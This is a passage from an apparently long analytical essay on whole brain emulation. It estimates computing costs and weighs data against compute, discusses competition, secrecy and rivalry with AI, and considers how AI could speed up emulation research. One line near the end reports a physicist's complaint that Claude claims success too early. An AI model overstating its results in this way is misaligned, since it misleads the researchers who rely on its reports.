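Another of their methods would be much less useful for an emulation. Instead of storing each synapse, the program can regenerate it from a random seed whenever it is needed to transmit a spike. In a smaller test, this cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because the wiring is random and never changes. A measured connectome has no such seed, and an emulation that learns has to store every change. Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model does not store individual synapses either. Simulations like these can therefore make a human emulation look easier to run than it would be.

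Press reports have also overstated the results. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had shown that its supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons. Golosio and colleagues, who include that team's leader, ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of a different machine and projected what JUPITER could hold. Their four-million-neuron model of part of a macaque's cortex ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex researcher quoted by Tangermann, cautions that a simulation can match the brain's size without being a simulation of the brain.

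Other researchers have used computing power to simulate neurons in more detail. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, said that much larger models were achievable with enough computing power. The human cortex has well over a thousand times as many neurons as the simulation.

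### What one emulation would cost to run

Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20 of today's GPUs, and a human brain about 20,000. One author's rough calculation from 2026, made with AI help, gives 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for a human brain. It assumes five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses, long-term plasticity and running at the speed of a real brain.

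Memory accounts for most of that requirement. With plasticity included, the synapses would take up about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes. The lower estimates assume that builders could delete at least half the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has tested this on an emulation, and doing so in an emulation of a particular person might also erase memories.

At $2 an hour for each chip, the emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of $40,000, running it continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. Prices will probably have fallen by the time anyone has a human brain emulation to run.

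The two estimates agree on about 20,000 chips partly by coincidence, since they assume different neurons. The memory estimate is fairly credible. Feng and colleagues' human-scale model, which has fewer synapses and no plasticity, needs at least 4,608 LineShine nodes, which together have about 2.7 million gigabytes of memory. The speed estimate is much less certain, because traffic between chips could slow the emulation severely.

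Neither estimate includes the cost of tuning the model, which would be most of the builders' work during the transition. Zanichelli and colleagues say they cannot give a reliable general figure because the cost depends on the model, the data and the tuning method. If correcting one fault took 10,000 test runs of ten seconds each, it would require 28 hours of simulated brain activity and cost about $1.1 million. If each run had to last a day, the correction would cost nearly $10 billion.

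### What extra computing power could speed up

More computing power would let builders add detail when a coarse model kept failing. For example, five compartments per neuron may be too few to reproduce the activity in its fine branches. Using 500 would multiply the arithmetic for the neurons by about a hundred. Neurons already account for most of the arithmetic in an event-driven emulation, so the more detailed version would need at least 200,000 H100s. Builders with that much capacity could quickly test whether the extra detail helped, or add it only in the region that was failing.

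Replacing a crude model with a finer one has limits. Simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover billionths of a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider simulating even a single neuron at that level unrealistic. A finer model also has more numbers to set, and if the scan did not record them, the builders would have to guess.

Builders could also use extra computers to test many possible repairs at once. Suppose they have a hundred candidate learning rules, and each needs a month-long trial. Testing them in turn at normal speed would take more than eight years. Testing them all at once would take one month, but at 20,000 H100s per trial it would need two million chips and cost about $2.9 billion. Testing the rules in emulated mice first would make sense, because on Schons's figures a mouse needs a thousandth as many chips, so the same hundred trials would cost about $2.9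 million. Only the rules that passed would need testing in a human emulation.

Running faster than real time would help most with learning faults that take a long time to appear. The 2026 calculation suggests that current hardware could run a human emulation at up to about five times normal speed, so a year of experience would take 73 days. In a system of 20,000 chips, each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need around 11 microseconds to advance them by one step of 0.1 milliseconds. That fits within the 20 microseconds available per step at five times normal speed, but not within the 10 available at ten times.

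Adding chips would give each one fewer neurons to update, but would not make messages travel faster. At a hundred times normal speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross one link in LineShine. Sending spikes in bundles might raise the speed limit somewhat, but an emulation running at that speed would probably still need a different kind of computer.

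### When data matters more

Faster computers would not have fixed the worm models. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has. Schons, like Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a lack of computing power does. Feng and colleagues, who had access to one of the world's fastest computers, agree that scarce recordings are a key challenge. They left plasticity out of their model because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

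This conclusion applies most clearly to building a first emulation. During the transition, the balance would depend on how fast the emulation ran and what each repair required. Suppose a round of correction needs two years of new brain data, followed by a trial lasting one year of brain time:

| Speed of emulation | Length of trial | Length of whole round |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 of normal | 120 years | 122 years |
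| 1/10 of normal | 10 years | 12 years |
| Normal | 1 year | 3 years |
| 5 times normal | 73 days | 2.2 years |
| 100 times normal | 4 days | 2.01 years |

At Fudan's speed, computing power would determine how long the transition took, and no amount of brain data would compensate for the slow computing. Once the emulation ran at normal speed, collecting data would take most of the time, and speeding the emulation up from five to a hundred times normal would save only about ten weeks. If a repair needed only retuning, however, the trial would take up nearly the whole round, and a faster computer would shorten the round almost in proportion to its speed.

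Computing power would also be decisive if the builders had the right data but could not yet use it. For example, they might have stained the tissue for hundreds of proteins but have enough computing power to model only a few. More computing power would help much less where many settings fit the recordings equally well, because running more variants would not show which was right. Computers could still help find an experiment for which the variants predicted different results, but someone would have to carry it out on living neurons.

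In principle, researchers could replace some of those experiments with computer simulations. Instead of growing neurons and measuring them, they could simulate the molecules inside a synapse to work out how it changes during learning. One such simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 hours on one processor core.

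Simulating a synapse's chemistry in more detail over the minutes or hours it takes to learn might cost between $20,000 and $2 million on GPUs, compared with $30 to $100 for a measurement in a dish. The simulation would show every step of the change, whereas the measurement destroys the neuron and shows only one moment. Each simulation might therefore be worth ten to a hundred measurements, but it would usually still cost more than that many measurements. Much cheaper computing or better algorithms could reverse that, but researchers would still have to measure how fast the molecules react and how many of each a synapse contains.

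## Competition between developers, and with AI

Developers will find it easier to pay for brain data and computing power if investors expect to profit. Several rival companies would also try more repairs than one would, and customers might pay extra for an emulation with fewer faults. But rivals tend to keep secrets and hurry to market, and some customers may be content with an emulation that never becomes dependable. AI may also take over the work developers hoped to sell.

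### Why investors might pay

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016), an economist at George Mason University, makes the most detailed economic case. He assumes that emulations have become cheap and works out what would follow. An employer could train one emulated lawyer and then copy her a million times, so training would cost very little per copy. Competition between copies would push most wages down to no more than about four times the cost of running the hardware. Hanson expects this to happen by the time developers have scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. The economy might then double every few weeks.

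In *Emulations Go Foom*, a 2008 essay from his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson described how the investment might begin. Exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought no investors who could raise a trillion dollars would spend it on a project with a 1% chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try if the cost fell below a billion.

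If being first to develop dependable emulation were worth $10 trillion, a 1% chance of succeeding would be worth $100 billion. A group with that chance could spend $1 billion and break even on average if it kept just 1% of the prize. If fifty groups each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded. That chance would be much lower if they all relied on the same mistaken theory of how neurons learn.

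Schons estimates that at today's prices, the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred times Hanson's threshold.

### What Hanson expects of the first emulations

In Hanson's essay, each project first aims for as much fidelity as it can afford, until someone produces an emulation that is "clearly sane and cooperative". This stage would include much of the transition from defective to dependable emulation, but Hanson doesn't estimate its length. He expects most projects to fail within a decade, because few investors tolerate losses for longer. If every round of correction needed a new scan taking three years, a project would finish only three rounds in that time. Later projects could avoid its mistakes if they knew what they were.

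Hanson expects news of a working emulation, even a very expensive one, to attract enormous investment. Any remaining faults would then get far more money and attention than earlier ones had. He also doubts that the leading developer could stay much more than a year ahead.

*The Age of Em* also considers how suddenly the economy would change over from human to emulated workers, which is a different interval from the transition. Like Bostrom, Hanson thinks the answer depends on which of three technologies matures last:

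| Last to mature | Changeover in the economy |
|---|---|
| Computers | Gradual and expected |
| Brain scanning | Sudden but expected |
| Models of brain cells | Sudden and unexpected |

If sufficiently powerful computers were the last required technology to arrive, developers might spend years running a few slow, expensive emulations, and could find many faults before there was a mass market. If cell models came last, the first working emulation would be cheap to run almost at once, and developers would be under pressure to sell it before they had time to look for faults that develop slowly, such as a drift in character.

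Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains of people at the peak of their careers. Such people would have little reason to volunteer while emulations were still defective. Hanson's earlier article *If Uploads Come First* (1994) suggested that many of the first people emulated might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of later revival. Cryonics patients seem more plausible subjects during the transition, but using them would make defects harder to correct, because builders would have to distinguish faults in their method from damage caused by illness, death or freezing.

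### A market for flawed emulations

An emulation might be profitable long before it was dependable. Hanson expects short-lived copies called "spurs" to do most of the work. An employer would create a spur at the start of a working day and retire or delete it by the end. A spur would not need plasticity that stayed stable for years. If the emulation became erratic after three months, the employer could keep restarting it from a saved state and never see the fault. Some copies would still have to learn new skills, but an employer could make a very large number of workers from one trained copy.

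Copying also weakens the commercial reason to develop a method that works on any brain. Hanson thinks a few hundred to a thousand people could supply the whole emulated workforce, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. A method that worked on one brain in ten might be good enough for that market, but it would be little use to an ordinary person who hoped to survive as an emulation.

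Some flaws would make an emulation unemployable. In his 1994 article, Hanson predicted that most "proto-uploads", models that got important details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. He thought an emulation with a sound mind could still do work such as writing novels or mathematics with very crude artificial senses and hands. Employers would therefore pay developers to remove the faults that keep an emulation from doing a job, but might not pay them to restore its childhood memories.

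Cutting costs could introduce new faults. At the rough estimate of $40,000 an hour on today's chips, an emulated lawyer would cost 400 times as much as a human lawyer who charged $100 an hour. In the 2008 essay, Hanson expected developers to try many shortcuts, check each time that the emulation stayed sane, and fairly easily make it hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this without understanding how the brain works. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed.

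Nobody can settle that disagreement until researchers know which details matter. In either case, if developers checked only for sanity, the cheap version that most customers bought might be less faithful than the expensive original. The cheap version's builders would have to retest it from the beginning.

### Price tiers and minimum standards

Linssen and Koene expect competing operators to offer emulations of different quality at different prices. A more expensive emulation might include more biological detail, run faster, or come with more frequent backups and better protection against computer viruses. Competition could lower the price of a given level of fidelity. But customers who could afford only the cheapest tier might have to live with mental or physical impairments, including disorders that do not occur in nature. Richer customers could buy extra speed and use it to earn more, which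 would widen the gap between rich and poor.

Customers could check an emulation's speed with a clock, but might need years to notice that its learning rules were wrong. Operators would therefore have more reason to compete on speed than on long-term fidelity. Agreed tests with published results would let a careful operator show customers why its emulations cost more. Without such tests, it could lose business to a cheaper rival that had skipped the work needed for long-term fidelity.

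Customers might also be unable to leave a bad operator. Linssen and Koene warn of lock-in if an emulation's design depends on one company's neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware. An operator would have less incentive to repair faults if its customers couldn't switch to another. Independent testers would also struggle to run the emulation on another machine, which is one of the simplest ways to check whether the hardware is causing a problem.

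Linssen and Koene suggest legal minimums for fidelity, backups and security, similar to human rights for emulations, and suggest that an emulated person could own the hardware they run on. Legal minimums would delay the first sales, but could bring dependable emulations sooner if developers would otherwise stop at the cheapest product that sold. Good standards would be hard to write before researchers knew which tests mattered, and a bad standard might lead every developer to perfect the wrong thing.

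Strict standards might move the work to countries without them. Hanson argued in 1994 that, without world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until some country allowed it. He also thought the delay would make the changeover more sudden, because computers and other supporting technologies would keep improving in the meantime.

### Secrecy and the speed of correction

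It is uncertain how much rivals would learn from one another. Hanson expected information to leak quickly between them, but in the published discussion of his essay, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that militaries have kept some for much longer. Shulman also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private company.

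A government could have the money and patience to run long tests that private investors might refuse to fund. Shulman imagined a government project that scanned only loyal experts, tested some copies to destruction and regularly returned the rest to saved states to keep their values from drifting. Those tests would be thorough but would mainly measure loyalty. Regular resets would also limit the effects of learning faults without fixing them, and outside scientists couldn't check the results.

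Secrecy slows correction because each team has to find the same faults for itself. Suppose ten teams have emulations with the same hundred faults, and each team finds ten of them at random in a year. Each team would know of only ten faults if it worked in secret, but about 65 if all the teams pooled their findings, allowing for duplicates.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that whether open development would also be safer depends on computer security. Openness appears to make the technology safer if developers can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They pointed to some arguments that good security is achievable and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

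They also thought emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects more gradual. This supports Hanson's argument about delay, but it concerns the danger to society rather than how long repairs would take.

Security also affects how quickly developers can correct faults. If thieves could easily steal an emulation, a responsible developer would have to keep it off public networks and let only a few trusted people test it. Hanson imagined pirates making millions of enslaved copies of a single stolen upload. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping each person's scan private while publishing their software, test methods and lists of known faults. That would preserve much of the benefit of openness, though outsiders could not investigate faults that appeared in only one person's emulation.

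Openness could also narrow the gap between developers. A developer five years ahead of its nearest rival could run a year-long test and still keep its lead, but one only a month ahead might skip the test. Shared data would therefore work best alongside a rule requiring every developer to complete the same tests before selling anything.

Work on the fruit fly shows how openness can help. Shiu and colleagues published their model, so Eon Systems and Minnick's team could build on it. Minnick's team then found faults in the model's sense of smell. Data has often been open too. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the release of a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and structure from the same zebrafish larva.

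The fear that emulation research could speed up AI is another reason for secrecy. In the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 forum post, its author hopes that professional norms and social stigma could make people afraid to share ideas that would advance AI. If emulation researchers adopted those norms, they might withhold what others needed to repair faults in an emulation's learning.

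### The present contestants

Eon Systems is the most openly ambitious company in the field. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse within two years, and eventually a human, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. To meet that schedule, Eon would need the mouse's wiring data much sooner than the US government's mapping programme is due to provide it. Otherwise it would have to guess most of the connections, and the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The company had published the code for its fly's brain model, but not the code that connected the model to a body.

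The non-profit groups are more interested in building the field than in competing with one another. Carboncopies says the early stages of emulation will be open source. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) records talks by researchers from different organisations, including Koene and Sandberg, and lists recipients of development grants.

China leads in simulation size, with the Fudan model and a later one on the LineShine supercomputer. The United States is putting public money into mapping the mouse brain, and European researchers are still developing simulation software after the end of the Human Brain Project. These efforts are hard to compare, because a huge simulation with guessed wiring can't be ranked against an accurate map of a small piece of mouse brain. Scientists from several countries also collaborate on some of the most important maps, including that of the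 male fly.

These groups are far from racing to build a dependable human emulation. They have different goals and no agreed test that one could pass first. For now, the field has few of the benefits or dangers of fierce competition. A convincing mouse emulation could change that quickly, especially if governments came to see human emulation as a source of military or economic power.

### AI as a rival

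Hanson's economic case depends on emulations becoming useful before other kinds of AI do. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says his book describes a world in which emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. The book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That assumption now looks wrong, because AI systems already write fiction and do research-level mathematics, the two jobs Hanson suggested for early uploads in 1994, and nobody has yet emulated a mouse.

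A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes language models as "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know". The models don't copy any of the brain's internal workings, but an employer who wants a contract drafted doesn't need them to.

AI also lowers the price that an emulation would have to match. If an AI system could do an hour of the lawyer's work for $1, the $40,000 emulation would be 40,000 times too expensive instead of 400 times. Its running costs would have to halve about fifteen times, rather than about nine, before it could compete. The price of AI would probably keep falling in the meantime.

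Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). They plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Most of the increase is for AI.

| Recipient | Money | Purpose |
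|---|---|---|
| Emulation research worldwide | Probably low tens of millions of dollars a year | Emulating brains |
| Hemispheric | $52 million in one round | AI that reads brain signals from outside the head |
| Flourish | $500 million in one round | Brain-inspired AI |
| 31 brain-implant and related companies | $4.32 billion over many years | Mostly medical devices |
| Four large technology companies, 2025 | About $410 billion | Capital spending, largely on data centres |
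| The same four companies, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | Capital spending, largely on data centres |

The four companies plan to spend about 25,000 times as much in 2026 as emulation research receives in a year, assuming it receives $30 million. The comparison is imperfect because data centres are expensive to build and equip, while emulation is still at the research stage. Emulation developers might eventually rent some of the data centres' computers. But the gap shows how little investors currently expect from emulation.

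Even investors interested in the brain tend to choose products that could sell sooner than emulation. Hemispheric raised $52 million for a model that reads the brain without surgery (Dina, 2026, *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*). The implant total in PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) includes $1.24 billion for Neuralink alone. Better implants might eventually provide useful recordings for emulation, but their makers can succeed without emulating anything.

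AI companies also compete for scarce staff and equipment. i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* reports that Flourish had hired about two dozen senior neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March 2026, including a scientist who helped launch the Open Connectome Project. The emulation field is so small that a few more companies like this could hire a noticeable share of its staff. SiliconANGLE reports that Flourish also plans to buy electron microscopes to study columns of cortex, so its staff will gain skills that emulation needs but will use them to build AI.

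Competition with AI could also push emulation projects to hurry. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that it might be worth racing to finish an emulation if Flourish or another group discovers how the brain learns but has not yet turned the discovery into a dangerous AI. Its reasoning is that the emulation project could then reveal little that AI developers did not already know. Racing would leave very little time to correct slow faults.

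### The motives that remain

People have medical and scientific reasons to pay for much of the necessary research, even if emulations never do ordinary jobs. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that better imaging has uses ranging from medicine to landmine detection. Drug researchers would also push developers to reproduce the brain's internal causal processes accurately, which an employer might not pay for.

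AI models of the brain may also compete with emulation for funding. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford has not disclosed how much. The scans cannot show individual synapses, so the result will be a simulation rather than an emulation. If it predicts disease or the effects of treatment well enough, some funders may see less need for an emulation.

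AI gives developers another motive to hurry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations of trusted people could multiply human thinking while more powerful AI is being developed. They would need to keep the originals' judgement and values, so a distorted emulation could be worse than none. They would also have to arrive in time to help, which would tempt developers to shorten the tests.

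AI is least likely to draw away customers who want emulation in order to survive, because a chatbot that imitates someone does not preserve them. These customers are also the hardest to serve, because the method would have to work on each one's own brain. If 10,000 people each paid $1 million in advance, developers would have $10 billion, enough for about eleven human wiring maps at Schons's target price.

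## AI systems doing the research

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and training more takes years. AI could remove that shortage, because a developer can run as many copies of a capable AI system as its computers can handle. Although AI may take away emulation's customers, it could also do much of the work of building and repairing emulations, so a transition that would take human researchers decades might take years.

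### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has advanced fastest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A computer checked every step of the proof, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

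AI has also become good at choosing experiments, at least in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*.

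The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's forecasters all think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

None of this tells us when an emulation will arrive. But even if the group's forecasts were fifteen years too early, AI would reach that level before the late 2040s, when Schons expects the first human emulation. AI would then be available throughout the transition from defective to dependable emulation.

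### The stages AI would speed up most

Neuron tracing is the clearest example of research AI could take over. Software already does most of the tracing, and AI that could reliably check the results would remove nearly all the human proofreading. AI could also write the code for a brain model and choose which settings to try. When several versions of the model fit the recordings equally well, it could look for an experiment that would tell them apart.

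An AI could also find known facts faster. Minnick's team repaired their fly model's escape pathway by adding electrical connections that biologists had already found in living flies. An AI that had read the whole literature could look for such facts about thousands of circuits at once, though nobody has made the measurements for most human circuits.

AI can help design some of the chemistry. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), researchers had Claude design proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, and it succeeded for 14. This work has typically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The antibodies used to stain brain tissue also work by sticking to a target, so similar methods might help produce the hundreds of molecular labels that an accurate emulation may need. But only 22 to 35% of Claude's individual designs worked, so somebody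 still had to make and test them.

Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that researchers used AI to speed up the imaging of brain microanatomy sevenfold. If the same gain applied to a whole human brain, a four-year scan would need about 7,000 electron microscopes instead of 48,000.

In the philosophy paper *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give two reasons why emulations may arrive sooner than current rates suggest. One is progress of this kind, including cleaning up noisy data, generating data to fill gaps, and a largely automated process for imaging brain tissue and reconstructing part of its wiring. The other is that AI might cause explosive economic growth by greatly increasing the supply of research labour, which would also speed up emulation. They still think detailed human emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all.

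Both reasons are about when emulation arrives, but they could also apply to repairs. Filling gaps with generated data would help a generic emulation more than an emulation of a specific person, in which a plausible guess could replace a real memory with an invented one.

The paper also describes an imaginary transition. A company in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is incoherent. After trial and error equivalent to several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone dreaming or psychotic. She thinks clearly only after another million years or so. Bradley and Saad use Emma to raise ethical questions and do not offer the figures as a forecast.

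Running a million years of brain activity would cost about $70 trillion at $40,000 an hour and five times normal speed. Choosing trials 2.3 times as efficiently would only cut that to $30 trillion. If repairs needed a search on that scale, AI would have to work out what was wrong with Emma instead of just trying settings faster.

### The work that stays physical

AI can plan experiments, but it can't make the chemistry or biology happen instantly. Brain tissue would still need days of chemical preparation, neurons in a dish would need months to mature, and an animal in a study of long-term memory would have to live through the period being studied.

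Robots could take over some of the handling in emulation research, which needs both chemistry and work with animals. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that automating work with animals is much harder.

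Some laboratory delays come from how the work is organised, and engineers can remove those. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a start-up, Capable, which announced a laboratory that could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six parts used AI to design drugs, and the others included rapid synthesis, cell testing and mouse testing. A similar laboratory for emulation could cut the time samples spend waiting between steps, but its neurons would still take months to grow.

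### Why the slow steps set the pace

Suppose a transition would take 40 years without AI, and that AI could do 80% of the work instantly. The other 20% would still take eight years, so the whole project would go only five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | No limit |
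|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Nobody has measured these shares for emulation, and 80% is only an example. Once AI is very fast, making it faster saves little time, and the total depends on how much of the work it cannot speed up. Halving the eight years of slow work would save four years, more than any further improvement in the AI could.

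A survey of scientists suggests that the slow steps in research are already becoming more of a bottleneck. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked more than 600 scientists how AI had affected their work. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

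Among survey respondents who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey covered all of science, and because it recruited through online panels, it may have included too many frequent AI users. Checking would probably be a bigger problem for an emulation project. An AI system could suggest a thousand learning rules in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to test them on living neurons to find out which was right.

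Economists analysed 207,000 research sessions for Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and modelled how AI might accelerate different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI and rise by at most 15 or 16 times if AI automated every non-physical step. The economists present these as scenarios, not predictions. Mapping a brain involves far more laboratory work than statistics does, so its maximum gain is presumably lower.

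Money could speed up some of the work that AI would not, by buying more scanning capacity. In the earlier illustration of a 20-year transition, scanning and repeats took 12 years, and steps that had to happen in order took 8. Suppose researchers spent six of those eight years working out what was wrong and two waiting for cells and animals. AI that did the thinking instantly would cut the total to 14 years. Ten times the scanning capacity would cut it to 9.2. With both, the transition would take 3.2 years, most of it spent waiting.

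### Schons's doubts

Schons expects AI to bring "extraordinary acceleration in some places", but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. The arithmetic supports him, since making each of ten consecutive steps ten times faster makes the whole chain only ten times faster, and one step that stays slow delays everything after it. He also points to the cost of equipment and the ethical constraints on using human brain tissue, which faster thinking would not remove. A new discovery could even enlarge the task, for example by adding molecules that have to be labelled.

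His argument is less convincing about failures. Suppose a full run from tissue to working model has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time. Only 21% of runs would succeed. If AI raised the success rate of 20 steps to 99.9% and did nothing for the other ten, 59% of runs would succeed, and builders would need fewer than half as many attempts. Because the success rates of the steps multiply, AI could save years by preventing wasted scans even if it could not make a scan any faster.

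### From superintelligence to a human emulation

A memo posted on a forum in 2026 gives the most detailed estimate of how quickly very advanced AI could produce a human emulation. It assumes superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, which would make tracing almost free and design experiments far better than people can. The physical work would remain, and most of it would have to happen in order:

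| Step | Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons work and change | 3 to 12 months | Grow two to four batches of neurons and experiment on them |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Scan at least one brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Prepare, image and trace the tissue with a huge number of microscopes |

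The lowest figures add up to seven months and the highest to twenty. The memo puts the minimum at roughly six months and says it could easily take more than a year. The estimate comes from one author, who used an AI model to help with the calculations.

The six-month figure requires almost everything to go right. Researchers would have to find the learning rules in the first batch of neurons and confirm them in the second, with molecular simulations replacing most other experiments. The mouse emulation would have to work on the first attempt, since each further attempt would add weeks or months. If researchers instead needed a hundred million measurements on neurons, they would need about 6,000 microscopes and 500 automated systems for growing cells to finish in a year.

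It also assumes spending around $10 billion to run the final scan in parallel. Completing that scan in four months would take about 48,000 microscopes. The world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year, so factories would have to increase production more than a hundredfold while the earlier experiments were under way. That might be possible in an economy full of superintelligent AI, but probably not in the first months after such AI appeared.

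The author doubts that a superintelligence would invent a better way to scan brains, because the information is spread through about 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in features some 15 nanometres across. Existing methods for living brains are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep. X-rays can image preserved tissue at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres without slicing it, but so far only in pieces tens of micrometres wide. Imaging a whole human brain this way would take millions of years at present speeds.

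The author admits not looking very hard for alternatives. Present speeds are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could build, because they come from machines that people designed for other purposes. The objection to scanning a living brain is stronger, because any method would have to get an enormous amount of data out of the tissue without damaging it.

### Faults that take years to appear

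The memo's timetable ends when a human emulation first exists. It includes testing on a mouse, but no time for repairing the human emulation if it turns out to be defective, so the move from defective to dependable would take additional time.

The memo's figures can still give a rough idea of how long repairs might take with superintelligent help. Suppose an emulation needs ten rounds of correction. Six need a week of retuning each, two need a new batch of neurons, which takes three months per round, and two need new neurons followed by a new human scan, which takes seven months per round. The ten rounds would take about 21 months. If all ten needed new neurons and a new scan, the total would be nearly six years.

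These totals do not include time for long trials. If the builders ran the emulation for one simulated year after each repair, at five times normal speed, ten trials would add two years. The transition would then last just under four years in the first case and nearly eight in the second. A single trial covering twenty years of simulated life would take another four years at that speed. Superintelligent engineers might build much faster computers, which would shorten the trials but not the growing and scanning.

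AI might make some of the longest trials unnecessary. Builders can read every synapse in an emulation, so an AI that monitored them all could notice connections strengthening by 0.1% a day long before the emulated person behaved oddly. But to recognise this as a fault, it would have to know that connections in a living brain do not strengthen in the same way. Researchers might need to follow living animals for months or years to establish that, and the animals would age at the normal rate even if a superintelligence ran the study. For human behaviour, AI could use studies that have already followed people for decades, though these contain no recordings of individual synapses.

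The builders would also need to trust the AI's verdict. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the physicist Matthew Schwartz, in an article about his research with Claude, complained that the model claims success too early. He also found that he could judge its claims in his own field but tended to agree with it in unfamiliar ones. Nobody can check whether an emulated woman will still be herself in ten years the way a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so human testers might insist on a long trial even after the AI had judged the emulation dependable.

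## Sandberg's probability model of the arrival date

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates the year in which the first human emulation becomes possible. Sandberg worked from historical computing prices and his own guesses about how long the research would take, whereas the timetables for superintelligent research start from AI that does not exist yet. His model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the year, and repeats this many times to see how often each year comes up. That year marks the start of the transition from defective to dependable emulation. The model does not estimate how long the transition would take, but it does estimate how cheap computing would be when it starts, which affects how quickly builders could begin repairs.

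### How the model picks a date

An emulation needs a computer that somebody can afford, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. It arrives when the last of these is ready:

arrival = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

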